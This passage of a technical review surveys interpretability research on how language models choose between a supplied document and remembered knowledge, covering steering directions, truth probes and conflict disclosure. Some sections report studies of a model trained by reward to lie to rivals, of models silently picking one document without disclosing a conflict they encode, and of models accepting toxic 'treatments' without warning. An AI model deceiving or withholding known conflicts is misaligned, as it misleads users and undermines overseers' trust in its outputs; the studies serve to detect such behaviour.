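The paper's own method, JuICE, tries to avoid this by keeping only heads that help under every type of conflict. It runs the model twice on the same prompt. The first run saves the outputs of the selected heads, and the second adds scaled copies of them, some positive and some negative. According to the paper, this almost completely reverses the model's preference for the document, even after coherent passages, and improves answers when there is no document. The saved outputs come from a run on the conflicting prompt, so the method doesn't bring in "Paris" from a run without the passage. The positive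 copies may amplify a signal for "Paris" that was already there, though the negative ones could account for much of the effect by weakening "London".

Feed-forward neurons can also affect copying. *Context Copying Modulation* studied entropy neurons, a very small group in the last layer that write mostly in directions the output matrix maps close to zero. They change how spread out the output probabilities are and have less effect on which word ranks first. Replacing each of these neurons' activations with its average changed whether the model gave the remembered answer, the document's or something else on 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts, depending on the model. The effect is tiny but real, since in most of the five models it was larger than the effect of nearly all of 100 random sets of neurons.

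Most of the switches also don't involve losing a remembered answer. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of answers that had matched neither source changed to the document's, compared with 0.5% of remembered answers. Intervening on random neurons changed 0.9% of remembered answers. The Llama results are therefore much better evidence that the neurons restrain copying than that they protect what the model remembers.

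### A switch in one direction

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of the model that determines whether it gives the document's answer or its own. This part is hard to isolate in natural knowledge conflicts, because the passages a model follows differ from those it resists. They therefore gave the model the same false passage and question twice, once with an instruction to ignore the context and once with an instruction to rely only on it.

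They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples of this task, training only its attention blocks. The passages contained false answers to questions about 23 kinds of relation, such as capitals and the makers of products. They counted a passage as correct only if the model gave the remembered answer under one instruction and the passage's answer under the other. On this measure, called pair accuracy, the fine-tuned model reached about 90% on new passages. The original model reached about 88% when the prompt included ten worked examples.

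They then located three parts of the computation by patching attention outputs at the last token, using pairs of prompts that differ in one respect:

| What the patch locates | Run that supplies the activations | Run that receives them |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of source | France, false sentence with London, told to ignore it: "Paris" | The same sentence and question, told to follow it: "London" |
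| The remembered answer | France, told to ignore the context: "Paris" | Italy, told to ignore the context: "Rome" |
| The document's answer | France, false sentence with London, told to follow it: "London" | France, false sentence with Rome, told to follow it: "Rome" |

They also patched the choice of source in the opposite direction. An algorithm searched for a small set of layers where patching would make the model output the answer from the run that supplied the activations. During the search, it read intermediate activations with a patchscope, which feeds an activation back through the model to see what word it represents.

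Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the source in either direction. When Minder and colleagues switched the model towards the document, the document's answer remained improbable until after layer 24. They concluded that layers 12 to 16 set the choice of source rather than carrying the answers, and that later layers act on that choice. Their results from patching in each answer were consistent with this order. The other run's remembered answer didn't transfer when they patched only layers 15 and 16. It became readable between layers 17 and 23, then faded unless they also patched layer 24. They could transfer the document's answer by patching only layers after 23, and neither answer transferred well without layer 24. They suggest that this layer loads one answer or the other, depending on the choice already made.

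Next, they asked whether a single direction in the residual stream could represent the choice. After layer 16, they split the last token's activation h into its component along a unit vector u and everything else, then replaced the component with a fixed number c:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + c·u

They found u by training it so that swapping in the component from a run with the opposite instruction would switch the answer. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set c by hand, to −6 for memory and +6 for the document. With the false sentence about London, for example, −6 should produce "Paris" and +6 "London".

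Setting the direction by hand gave the fine-tuned model a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for written instructions. The same direction also worked in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without fine-tuning for the task. With no instruction or worked examples, setting it gave 73%, well above the model's accuracy with a written instruction about which source to use. In the base model, setting the direction gave 0% without examples, but with ten examples it gave higher accuracy than the written instruction. Minder and colleagues found comparable directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B.

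Two findings make it less likely that this direction works through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The direction transferred to models that had not learned the task, and in models that followed written instructions better, the two instructions differed more along it (correlation 0.908). The direction is also at roughly the depth where Zhao and colleagues' source probe peaks, which is about layer 16 in Llama3-8B.

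### Where "Paris" is while the model follows the document

Minder and colleagues did not directly test whether the model computes "Paris" when told to follow the context. In their patching experiments for the remembered answer, the model was told to ignore the context in both runs. Their account implies that the remembered answer isn't loaded at the last token when the model is told to follow the context, because the choice between context and memory determines which answer the later layers fetch. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found in the same model family, where the heads they studied encoded the user's wrong option instead of the correct one from layer 17 upwards.

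In Minder and colleagues' prompts, the false sentence comes first, followed by the instruction and then the question. These models attend only to earlier text, so their activations over the false sentence are the same whichever instruction follows. If a model retrieves "Paris" on reading "France" in that sentence, it does so even when the instruction is to follow the document. Its activations can differ only over the instruction and the question.

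The steering experiment gives a more general reason to look at earlier tokens. The edit sets one number at the last token to the same value for every question, so it can't contain the name of a capital. It also can't affect the activations at earlier tokens, which are the same as in the unedited run that outputs "London". If the model now outputs "Paris", that answer must already have been in those activations or in the last token's vector, or the layers above 16 must have computed it at the last token.

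Minder and colleagues have some evidence that the feed-forward blocks there do not compute "Paris". They patched the outputs of these blocks at the last token, in every layer, from the question about France into the question about Italy, and this did not bring in "Paris". The remaining explanation is that attention heads above layer 16 fetch it from earlier tokens. If so, the run that writes "London" already contains either "Paris" or something that a head can turn into "Paris" in one step.

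The second possibility keeps this from being proof. A head multiplies whatever it copies by its own weights, and those weights can contain knowledge. When Campregher and colleagues examined the weights of one Pythia head, the words it encoded most strongly were clearly about locations and languages. A head like that might read "France" and write "Paris" even if "Paris" was nowhere in the activations it read.

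Minder and colleagues' arithmetic test shows that a working switch doesn't imply a stored answer. One prompt states that 5 = 9 and asks for (5 + 1)/2. The answer is 3 under the normal meaning of 5, or 5 if the model follows the prompt. Setting the direction by hand worked about as well as written instructions, or better, on such problems too, although both methods did worse than on ordinary facts. The model has to calculate the 3 during the run, so the switch can evidently select how the model works out an answer, not just whether it outputs a fact it retrieved earlier.

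Repeating the edit at higher layers would help to separate these explanations. If an edit just below the output still made the model switch to its remembered answer, few layers would remain for a head to retrieve "Paris", so the last token's vector would probably contain it already. If the edit stopped working soon after layer 16, a head would have to retrieve the answer after the edit. Blocking attention from the last token to "France" after the edit would then show whether the retrieval depends on that token.

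Retention at earlier tokens is also weaker than the phrase "its own answer" suggests. GPT-2 may associate "iPhone" with "Apple" before it has read the false word "Google", because the name comes first in the sentence. Ortu and colleagues found that the fact's score in early layers was highest at the subject, but Dotsinski and colleagues attribute much of this to names that contain the answer, and did not find the same pattern in Pythia. Even a real association would appear in any text that mentioned the iPhone, whether or not the text contradicted it.

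### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

Minder and colleagues trained a single direction, whereas SpARE selects from a large library of directions. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, developed it as a follow-up to their conflict and source probes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions, most of which have zero strength on any given text:

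h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

Each f is a direction, or feature, each z is the strength of its feature, and b is a constant vector. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable property, so an edit can change one property without disturbing the others.

The researchers sort conflicting prompts by whether the model gave the document's answer or the remembered one. They then rank features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's strength reduces uncertainty about that outcome, and keep the highest-ranked ones. They count a feature as a document feature if it is stronger on average when the model follows the document, and as a memory feature otherwise. For Gemma2-9B, they use fewer than 0.05% of the features in six layers.

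To steer towards memory, SpARE weakens the document features and strengthens the memory features:

amount removed = min(current strength, average when following the document)

amount added = max(average when following memory − current strength, 0)

If a document feature averages 3 and its current strength is 5, SpARE removes 3. If the current strength is 2, it removes only 2, because a feature's strength can't be negative. It adds 3 to a memory feature that averages 4 and currently has strength 1. SpARE multiplies these changes by a constant and adds them to the activation at the last token of the prompt. In Llama3-8B it does this at layers 13 to 16, almost the same layers where Minder and colleagues located the choice.

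Without steering, Llama3-8B gave the remembered answer on 26.6% of conflicting prompts from NQSwap and 19.0% of those from Macnoise. ActAdd, an earlier method that adds a fixed vector to the activations, raised these figures to 37.9% and 26.2%. Zhao and colleagues report that SpARE beats existing steering methods by 10%. If that means 10 percentage points and applies to ActAdd on NQSwap, SpARE restores the remembered answer on slightly under half of the prompts. They also report that it beats worked examples in the prompt by 7%, so showing the model how to ignore a passage achieves much of the same effect.

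These success rates are hard to compare with the 73% and 83% from Minder and colleagues, because pair accuracy requires the document's answer as well as the remembered one and the two studies use different passages and questions. SpARE relies on features that correlate with the outcome. Some of these may only track something like how familiar the subject is, and strengthening them wouldn't necessarily change which source the model uses. SpARE's ranking may also leave out useful features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, on several text-generation tasks, that choosing the top-ranked features one by one can miss similar features ranked lower, and that adding these improved steering.

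The autoencoder's reconstruction is too rough to replace the activation. When Zhao and colleagues edited the strengths and rebuilt the whole activation from them, accuracy dropped to nearly zero. Adding only the change avoids this by preserving the part of the activation that the autoencoder can't reproduce. The main scores count only exact matches with the desired answer, so they don't measure damage to other abilities. PH3 and boosting the GPT-2 heads both made models worse on prompts with no false information, so a steering method also needs testing on prompts with no passage or a correct one.

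SpARE's edit uses averages over many questions, so it is unlikely to contain "Paris" specifically. Like Minder and colleagues' switch, it leaves the earlier tokens unchanged and intervenes about halfway up the model. The roughly 16 layers after that point could have retrieved any answer that the edit restores.

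## Truth probes that change with the context

Truth probes are meant to test whether the model treated "Paris" as true while writing "London", which restoring "Paris" doesn't show. If a model held a fixed inner answer, a truth probe should give "The capital of France is Paris" the same rating after any passage. In several studies the rating changes with the preceding text, and in some it reverses.

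### What a premise does to the rating

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied the simplest case, in which one or more premises come before a hypothesis. Their main dataset, EntailmentBank, consists of school science questions. One item asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises are that New York lies in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, and the hypothesis is that one of the options, December or June, is the correct answer. The premise effect is the change in the probe's rating of the hypothesis:

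PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

Here p(h) is the probability that the probe assigns to the hypothesis on its own, and p(h; q⁺) is the probability it assigns when the prompt first affirms the premises. If the probability for "December" rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the premise effect is 0.3.

The effect was large even for probes trained without premises. In Llama2-7B, one such probe at layer 16 gave hypotheses an average score of 0.50 without premises, 0.78 with supporting premises and 0.24 with contradicting ones. Schouten and colleagues found no layer of this model where a probe both beat chance and was unaffected by the premises, so none of their probes measures what Llama2-7B treats as true regardless of the text.

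Some of the movement is unrelated to the premises' meaning. Replacing the premises with random letters moved the same probe's rating about as far, on average, as the real premises did. That average ignores direction, and the real premises mostly moved the rating in the right direction, so their effect isn't just noise. Still, a change in one statement's rating after one passage is weak evidence that the passage's content caused it. Probes trained with premises in the prompt were steadier, and random letters moved their ratings only about half as far as real premises did.

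### Taking the text at its word

Schouten and colleagues also had the prompt call the premises incorrect. In EntailmentBank this creates a small knowledge conflict, because the prompt now denies something the model probably learned, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere. If the model takes the text at its word, a denied premise should no longer support the hypothesis, and the rating should fall to p(h) or below. If the model relies on its own judgement of the premise, the word "incorrect" should make no difference. Each possibility has its own error score:

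stated-premise error = max{[p(h; q⁻) − p(h)] / PE, 0}

own-judgement error = |[p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)] / PE|

Here p(h; q⁻) is the rating after denied premises. The paper calls the error scores E3 and E4. Suppose a hypothesis gets 0.5 on its own and 0.9 after affirmed premises. If it gets 0.5 after denied premises, the stated-premise error is 0 and the own-judgement error is 1. If it stays at 0.9, the stated-premise error is 1 and the own-judgement error is 0. The errors can't both be zero, so the lower one shows which description fits better.

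The second dataset, SNLI, uses descriptions of pictures that the model never sees. These are the results for the most accurate logistic-regression probes trained with premises:

| Model | Data | Supported hypothesis, premises affirmed | Supported hypothesis, premises denied | Stated-premise error | Own-judgement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Science questions | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
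| Llama2-13B | Science questions | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama2-7B | Picture descriptions | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Llama2-13B | Picture descriptions | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

On science questions, the account that takes the premises as stated fits much better. On picture descriptions, the own-judgement account has the lower error, probably because the probe responds to the content of the description and mostly ignores the word "incorrect" after it. The model has no judgement of its own to use here, since it can't know whether four children are playing in some water in a picture it hasn't seen.

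The probes behind the science results may also have learned to detect whether the text supports an answer, because they were trained on prompts with affirmed premises, where the supported answer was always the correct one. Probes trained without premises avoid this problem, and they too had lower stated-premise errors than own-judgement errors. For logistic regression, the two errors were 0.21 and 1.36 in the 7B model, and 0.63 and 1.34 in the 13B model.

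In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned model fitted the stated-premise account better than the base model did. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation. Early layers are harder to interpret because probes there may respond to negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that at layer 7, a direction that misclassifies negated sentences explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, while a direction that works with or without negation explained about 10%. The second direction became the stronger one only in the middle layers.

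A causal experiment tested whether a premise's rating affects the hypothesis's rating. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13B, the researchers moved the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" along the probe's direction, without changing the text. Supported hypotheses then got lower ratings and contradicted ones got higher ratings, as expected if the model uses this direction to draw inferences. The largest drop was about 10 points, compared with premise effects of roughly 20 to 40 points for that model's best probes. The model therefore seems to use the direction for some of the inference, but the experiment measured the probe's rating of the hypothesis, not the model's answer.

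### Ratings that reverse during a conversation

Larger changes appear in a newer model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They put a yes/no question to the model, wrote in each answer in turn, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". This gives a reading even for the answer the model would not have chosen. A linear probe, trained on generic questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, gives each answer a factuality score φ. The factuality margin is

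margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the other answer, and the sum runs over all the questions. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5. If a later context changes the scores to −1 and 2, it subtracts 3. A context that lowers both answers equally leaves the margin unchanged, so a negative margin means that the probe now favours the wrong answers overall.

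In the first test, a game of "opposite day", the user asks for the opposite of every real answer and the conversation includes two examples. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary prompts is also the factual answer. They therefore trained a new probe to favour the factual answer in both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, and used it for the later experiments.

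The new probe's ratings also reversed after some conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After each conversation, accuracy on general facts was still 95.0%, and the margin stayed positive. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras, and both margins became negative. The question "Do you experience qualia?" has no agreed answer (Lampinen and colleagues count the denial as factual), but the ratings also reversed on the chakra questions, which are less ambiguous.

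The researchers inserted the text of both conversations as though Gemma had written it, but a consciousness conversation that Gemma did take part in had a similar effect. The reversal appeared in nearly every layer where the probe could read factuality, starting around layers 24 to 26. It was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4B version. Qwen3 14B also showed the opposite-day reversal, but it initially answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, so the other tests would have meant little.

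The conversation can also change what steering does. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that biases Gemma towards "Yes" when they add it just before the answer. After the chakra conversation, the same edit biased Gemma towards "No". After the consciousness conversation, the edit worked much as it had originally. A direction found in short prompts may therefore affect the model's computation differently later in a conversation, as well as mean something different to an outside reader.

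### Roles, stories and documents

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role rather than revising what it knows. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The ratings swung back and forth with the speaker, whereas a settled assessment of the question wouldn't change every turn. In the chakra conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticises its earlier answers also moved the margin back considerably, though not to a clearly positive value.

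Fiction changed the ratings much less than the conversations did. When the model's turn contained a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the ratings barely changed. They changed somewhat more with a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model reading it.

The implications for a false document are unclear because the conversations and stories differ in two ways. The conversations state their claims in earnest and portray the model as someone who holds them, while the stories do neither. A passage that presents London as the capital of France states its claim in earnest but doesn't portray the model as holding it. Giving a model the same claims as an encyclopedia entry, as a story and as its own earlier answers would show which feature matters.

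Evidence on personas suggests that giving a model a role is not enough to change a truth probe's ratings much. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 10 historical figures and five generic characters from past eras. They compared falsehoods that a character would have believed, such as Darwin's likely view that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. With a system prompt describing the character, the model adopted the identity in every test, but the probe rated the falsehoods the character would have believed only slightly above the others. The probe still worked in the chat format, where it could rank true statements above false ones (area under the ROC curve 0.92).

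Gemma's ratings seem to reverse when the context states the disputed claims in earnest. The conversations that reversed them were about those claims, whereas the persona prompts described a person's era, style and limits of knowledge, so stating the claims may matter more than adopting a role. The story about the sun also states its claims, but as fiction, and it had almost no effect. A false document states its claims in earnest, so a passage about London could raise the probe's rating of London. However, neither study tested a document, and the difference between their results could also come from the models or the probes.

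### Toasters and mustard gas in clinical trials

Reports of clinical trials are among the most trustworthy-looking documents. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, used them to build MedCounterFact, a set of 809 medical questions. They began with 203 questions from expert reviews that ask whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. They replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the trial reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance, so a model might read that patients did better on mustard gas.

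The test covered nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. Without the reports, the models were more likely to choose "uncertain" for a substituted treatment than for the real one. With the reports, they mostly gave the same answers for both. Telling them to be sceptical and to question whether the claims were plausible helped little. With that instruction, substitution raised the average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. An automated check of 1,600 sampled responses found no refusals.

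The models' written reasoning sometimes noticed the problem. Mo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the responses into three groups:

| What the reasoning does | Example | Without trial reports | With trial reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises explicitly that the treatment is implausible | Says that cocaine would not be part of an antiretroviral therapy and questions the article | Mostly below 20% of responses, and only for some substitutions | Largely absent |
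| Shows doubt or reinterprets the word | Suggests that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material | Often above 80% for everyday objects, much rarer for the rest | Drops sharply for everyday objects |
| Shows no sign of noticing | Works out percentages for the "ladder" arm of a trial | Common for everything except everyday objects | Up to 80% for toxic substances |

In a check of 70 responses, Claude's labels matched the human labels 90% of the time. A trace with no sign of doubt doesn't rule out doubt in the activations, because a model may detect a problem without writing it down.

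Two remedies tested on smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, also had limited success. In one, the models first answered from memory and then saw that answer alongside the reports. In the other, a separate model flagged implausible evidence for them. Both made the reasoning more likely to mention the problem and slightly increased uncertainty, but the models still tended to follow the reports.

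These answers are weaker evidence than they seem that the models changed their assessments. When the prompt includes the reports, it also instructs the model to answer from them. A careful person could follow that instruction and say that the reports show a better outcome in the toaster group, without believing that toasters treat anything. The models still deserve criticism for failing to warn the reader.

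### When "toaster" becomes a treatment

Mo and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish everyday objects from medical treatments in Qwen2.5-7B. They presented 50 terms of each kind, one at a time, and trained the probe on the final layer's activations at the last token. In cross-validation, it classified 95.2% of new terms correctly. They then applied the probe to every mention of "toaster" in the false trial reports. After about six mentions, it consistently classified the word as a treatment.

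The vector for "toaster" also drifted away from its value at the first mention and settled after roughly the same number of mentions. The vector for the original treatment's name changed little and was stable by the second mention. As a control, the researchers replaced random nouns with "toaster" in sentences from other trial reports. The probe didn't fully classify the word as a treatment in those sentences, so medical vocabulary and repetition alone can't explain the shift. Mo and colleagues infer that the model briefly uses information about toasters and then rapidly loses it.

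One word in one model is too little evidence for that inference. The final layer is also a poor place to look for lost knowledge, because its activations directly determine the prediction of the next word. After "toaster" in a coherent trial report, likely next words include "group" and "arm", as they would after the name of a drug. In the control, where "toaster" replaces nouns at random, the word has no consistent role and the next words don't follow this pattern. The probe could therefore be responding to what usually comes after a treatment's name.

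The probe was also trained only on isolated words, so its 95.2% accuracy doesn't show how well it works in running text. It classifies words and doesn't judge whether statements are true. In these reports, "toaster" names whatever the patients received, so a model could learn this local use of the word and still represent toasters as kitchen appliances. A test for lost knowledge would probe other properties at the later mentions, such as whether the object is electrical, and would include middle layers. If those properties remained readable, the model would have gained a new use for the word without losing the old one.

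### A reversed rating is not a lost answer

The reversals in Gemma could mean that the model's assessment of the facts changed, or that the probe tracks what is true within the text or role. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly distinguishes factual correctness from grounding in a supplied text, since an answer that follows a false text can be grounded but factually wrong.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily a probe can confuse two such properties. In its game, the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an area under the ROC curve of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, far below chance. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored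 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them, although the first score alone might suggest that the model had suppressed it.

With allies, the true value and the expected answer are always identical, so the training data can't determine which of them a probe learns. With rivals they are opposites, so for any probe trained only on allies

score as a truth probe + score as an expected-answer probe = 1

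The first opposite-day probe had the same ambiguity, and Lampinen and colleagues removed it in much the same way, by training on both kinds of prompt. They didn't do this for the chakra and consciousness conversations. The reversed ratings in those conversations show that a probe trained on other contexts fails, but a newly trained probe might still recover the factual answer.

A probe that works in these games may not work with documents. The model has to work out the right answer first in both games, as it does with the swapped labels that Halawi and colleagues used, but not when it copies "London" or agrees with claims about chakras. In Jayabahu's main experiments, the prompt also states the true value, so the probe may be reading a retained copy. In another version, the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000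 by layer 24, which makes simple copying less likely. But none of the models he tested deceived reliably in that version, and the information still came from the prompt rather than memory.

Training a new probe for each context can itself create differences between contexts. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. Scores on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when he trained a new ally-only probe for each version, but from 0.875 to 1.000 when he used one fixed probe for all of them. A fixed probe can also fail, because the model's representation of truth may change with the context. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that adding context changes the direction and relative size of the vectors that represent truth, in ways that depend consistently on the layer. A study of documents should therefore report results from both a fixed probe and retrained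 ones.

### Separating the two readings

A probe that tracks what is true within the text or role would explain the rapid swings in the scripted argument better than a lasting change in the model's assessment would. It would also explain why the readings on general facts stay stable, since someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. The persona results fit this explanation less well, because a probe that simply tracked the speaker's view should have moved further when Llama was playing Darwin.

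None of this rules out a temporary change of assessment. The weights stay the same during a conversation, so any assessment of the chakra claims has to come from a new computation that includes the conversation. For the model to have a remembered answer, a second assessment that ignores the conversation would have to exist alongside it. Models can sometimes encode two viewpoints at once. Schouten and colleagues cite Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), who used linear probes to decode both what a character in a short story believed and what was true in the story. But the text supplied both viewpoints there too.

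For documents, the most direct test would use four kinds of statement:

| | The passage supports it | The passage contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "The capital of France is Paris", after an accurate passage | "The capital of France is Paris", after the passage about London |
| False | "The capital of France is London", after the passage about London | "The capital of France is London", after an accurate passage |

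Researchers would train one probe to separate true statements from false ones and another to separate statements the passage supports from those it doesn't. They would then test both on facts and passages absent from training, using only runs in which the model gave the document's answer. If the truth probe still worked, the model would be encoding truth separately from what the passage supports. If the truth probe failed with the false passage but worked with the accurate one, and other types of probe failed too, the model would have changed its assessment of the fact or never made one separate from the passage.

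Even a successful probe might find information that has little influence on the output. In Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma, adding the direction from the probe with the perfect score made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version that deceived because of its instructions, the worse probe's direction affected the answers more than the better probe's. Probe results therefore need to be compared with behaviour that depends on what the model treats as true.

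Sturgeon and colleagues tried two such comparisons. They had the model state a falsehood, then either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. They scaled the probe scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After Llama was fine-tuned on a character's answers, its scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When challenged, it defended 14.2% of these beliefs, compared with 64.9% of true statements that the character would also have accepted. Fine-tuning that makes a model broadly misaligned raised the scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. That model defended 56% of the false statements in its test and reasoned from 82% of them. Larger changes in probe scores therefore went with stronger commitment to the falsehoods, although the correlation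 across individual statements was only 0.21.

The same tests would work after a false document. Once the model has answered "London", a researcher could ask in which city an ambassador to France would normally live, without mentioning the passage. If the model answered "Paris", it would not be using the document's claim as a general fact. An answer of "London" would be harder to interpret, because the passage is still in the prompt and the model may treat the question as being about it. Yamin and colleagues found that models can struggle to work out the consequences of a false premise, so failing to reason from the claim isn't clear evidence of disbelief either. The ambassador question therefore needs a control in which the passage states an invented fact about an unfamiliar country, so that the model has no remembered answer.

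## Whether models disclose a conflict they encode

A model that answers "London" could add that the passage contradicts what it learned. If it doesn't, its activations may still encode the conflict, which the medical reasoning traces also didn't rule out. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to compare activations with written answers on the same prompts. The closest study so far makes this comparison for two documents that contradict each other, not for a document that contradicts the model's memory.

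### Recognising a conflict when asked

A simpler comparison uses only what models write. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave five models two opposing roles in the same prompt, such as buyer and seller, without indicating which should take priority. When asked directly whether both roles could be satisfied, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses. When carrying out tasks in those roles, they stated the conflict in only 22% of responses, mentioned some tension in another 36% and gave no sign of conflict in 42%.

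Lee and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the conflict without disclosing it. But asking a model directly whether two roles conflict prompts a comparison that it may never make while giving advice about a sale. All eight pairs of roles conflict, so a model that called every pair incompatible would get a perfect score. Adding compatible pairs would test for this, but only the model's activations could show whether it had encoded the conflict while giving advice.

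The required format can also rule out disclosure. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models searched texts of about 1,000 words that contained two contradictory statements, and they almost always gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt included the instruction "Answer with only the full name." When it was removed, models mentioned the conflict more often, but still not in most cases.

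### Two documents, one answer

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, directly compared models' activations with what the models disclosed. They used 1,500 questions from FaithEval, each with two documents that support different answers. They worked mainly with Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 24 layers, and repeated part of the work on Gemma 3 1B. Both models are far smaller than those people normally use with documents.

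Without an instruction to report disagreements between documents, Qwen acknowledged them in 10.9% of responses. When Assefa and Cho told it to notify the reader of "any conflict or mismatch in the documents", that rose to 35.3%, including 22.4% that left the question open. But 47.1% of responses still gave one document's answer without mentioning the conflict, and the rest were cut off or too poor to classify. Another language model assigned these labels, and a manual check found them useful but noisy at the boundary between plain answers and those that mention the conflict but favour one side.

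To find out which document the model was using, the researchers ran 500 questions with the documents in both orders. They recorded activations while Qwen was writing its answer, averaged them separately for answers taken from the first and second documents, and subtracted the first average from the second to get a direction. At layer 13, an activation's component along this direction separated the two cases almost perfectly on new questions, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. Gemma reached 0.98 at layer 12. Because each answer appeared in both positions, the direction can't just reflect particular answers.

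The answer being written already reveals which document it came from, which makes this accuracy less surprising. Anyone with both documents could match the answer to its source. The choice is hidden only from a reader who doesn't know that a second document gave a different answer.

Assefa and Cho identified a small set of feed-forward neurons that contribute to the direction. In control tests, these neurons' signal was more extreme when the documents disagreed than when the prompt contained two copies of one document, a document and its paraphrase, or a single document. The agreeing pairs included both the accurate and the misleading document, so odd prose in one of them can't explain the difference. The effect also held on 55 questions where the model's answer without documents matched neither document, so a conflict with memory is an unlikely explanation.

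Adding or subtracting the direction can change which document the model uses, though the effect in Gemma was small. Steering changed the model's choice of document in 28 of 960 runs, compared with 2 of 960 for a random direction, and 27 of the 28 changes went the intended way.

### Why disclosure looks later and weaker

Assefa and Cho found a second direction by comparing responses that acknowledged the disagreement with one-sided answers to the same prompt. It distinguished them best at layer 17, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77 for any acknowledgement and 0.86 for responses that left the question open. For Gemma, the figures were 0.82 and 0.91, also at layer 17. They concluded that disclosure is a weaker signal than source choice and appears in later layers.

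"Later" here refers only to depth in the network. The disclosure signal was read at the last token before the response, and the source signal was read while the model was writing its answer, so the disclosure signal came first in time. The order of the layers therefore doesn't show that Qwen picks a document and then decides whether to mention the other one.

The difference in strength may also come partly from how the researchers measured the two signals. They obtained the source label by matching text, and it describes words the model is writing at that moment. The disclosure label is another model's judgment of a whole response that hasn't started. Reading both signals at the last token before the response would be fairer.

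They also tried steering Qwen to disclose conflicts more often, scaling the edits to the size of the activations. They tested this on 141 questions where Qwen had ignored the instruction to report a conflict. The best version added one direction at layer 17 and another at layer 23, and led Qwen to acknowledge the disagreement on 58 of the questions, or 41%. The rate was nearly the same, 46 of 109, on questions where Qwen's answer without documents matched neither document. To be useful as a warning, the steering would also have to leave answers unchanged when the documents agree.

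Qwen probably had no remembered answer to disclose for most of these questions. When it answered 1,386 of them without documents, it gave neither document's answer on 82%. The two contradictory documents also put both answers in the prompt, whereas "Paris" has to come from the model's weights. *Hidden Commitment* therefore shows that a small model can fail to mention a disagreement that affects its activations, but it doesn't show that models fail to mention disagreements between a document and their own knowledge.

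### Conflicting instructions

Instructions can also conflict. The developer's system prompt is supposed to take priority over the user's message, but models often follow the user. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 120,000 prompts. In one example, the system prompt required at least 10 sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. Other prompts put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to people of different status, such as a chief executive and an intern.

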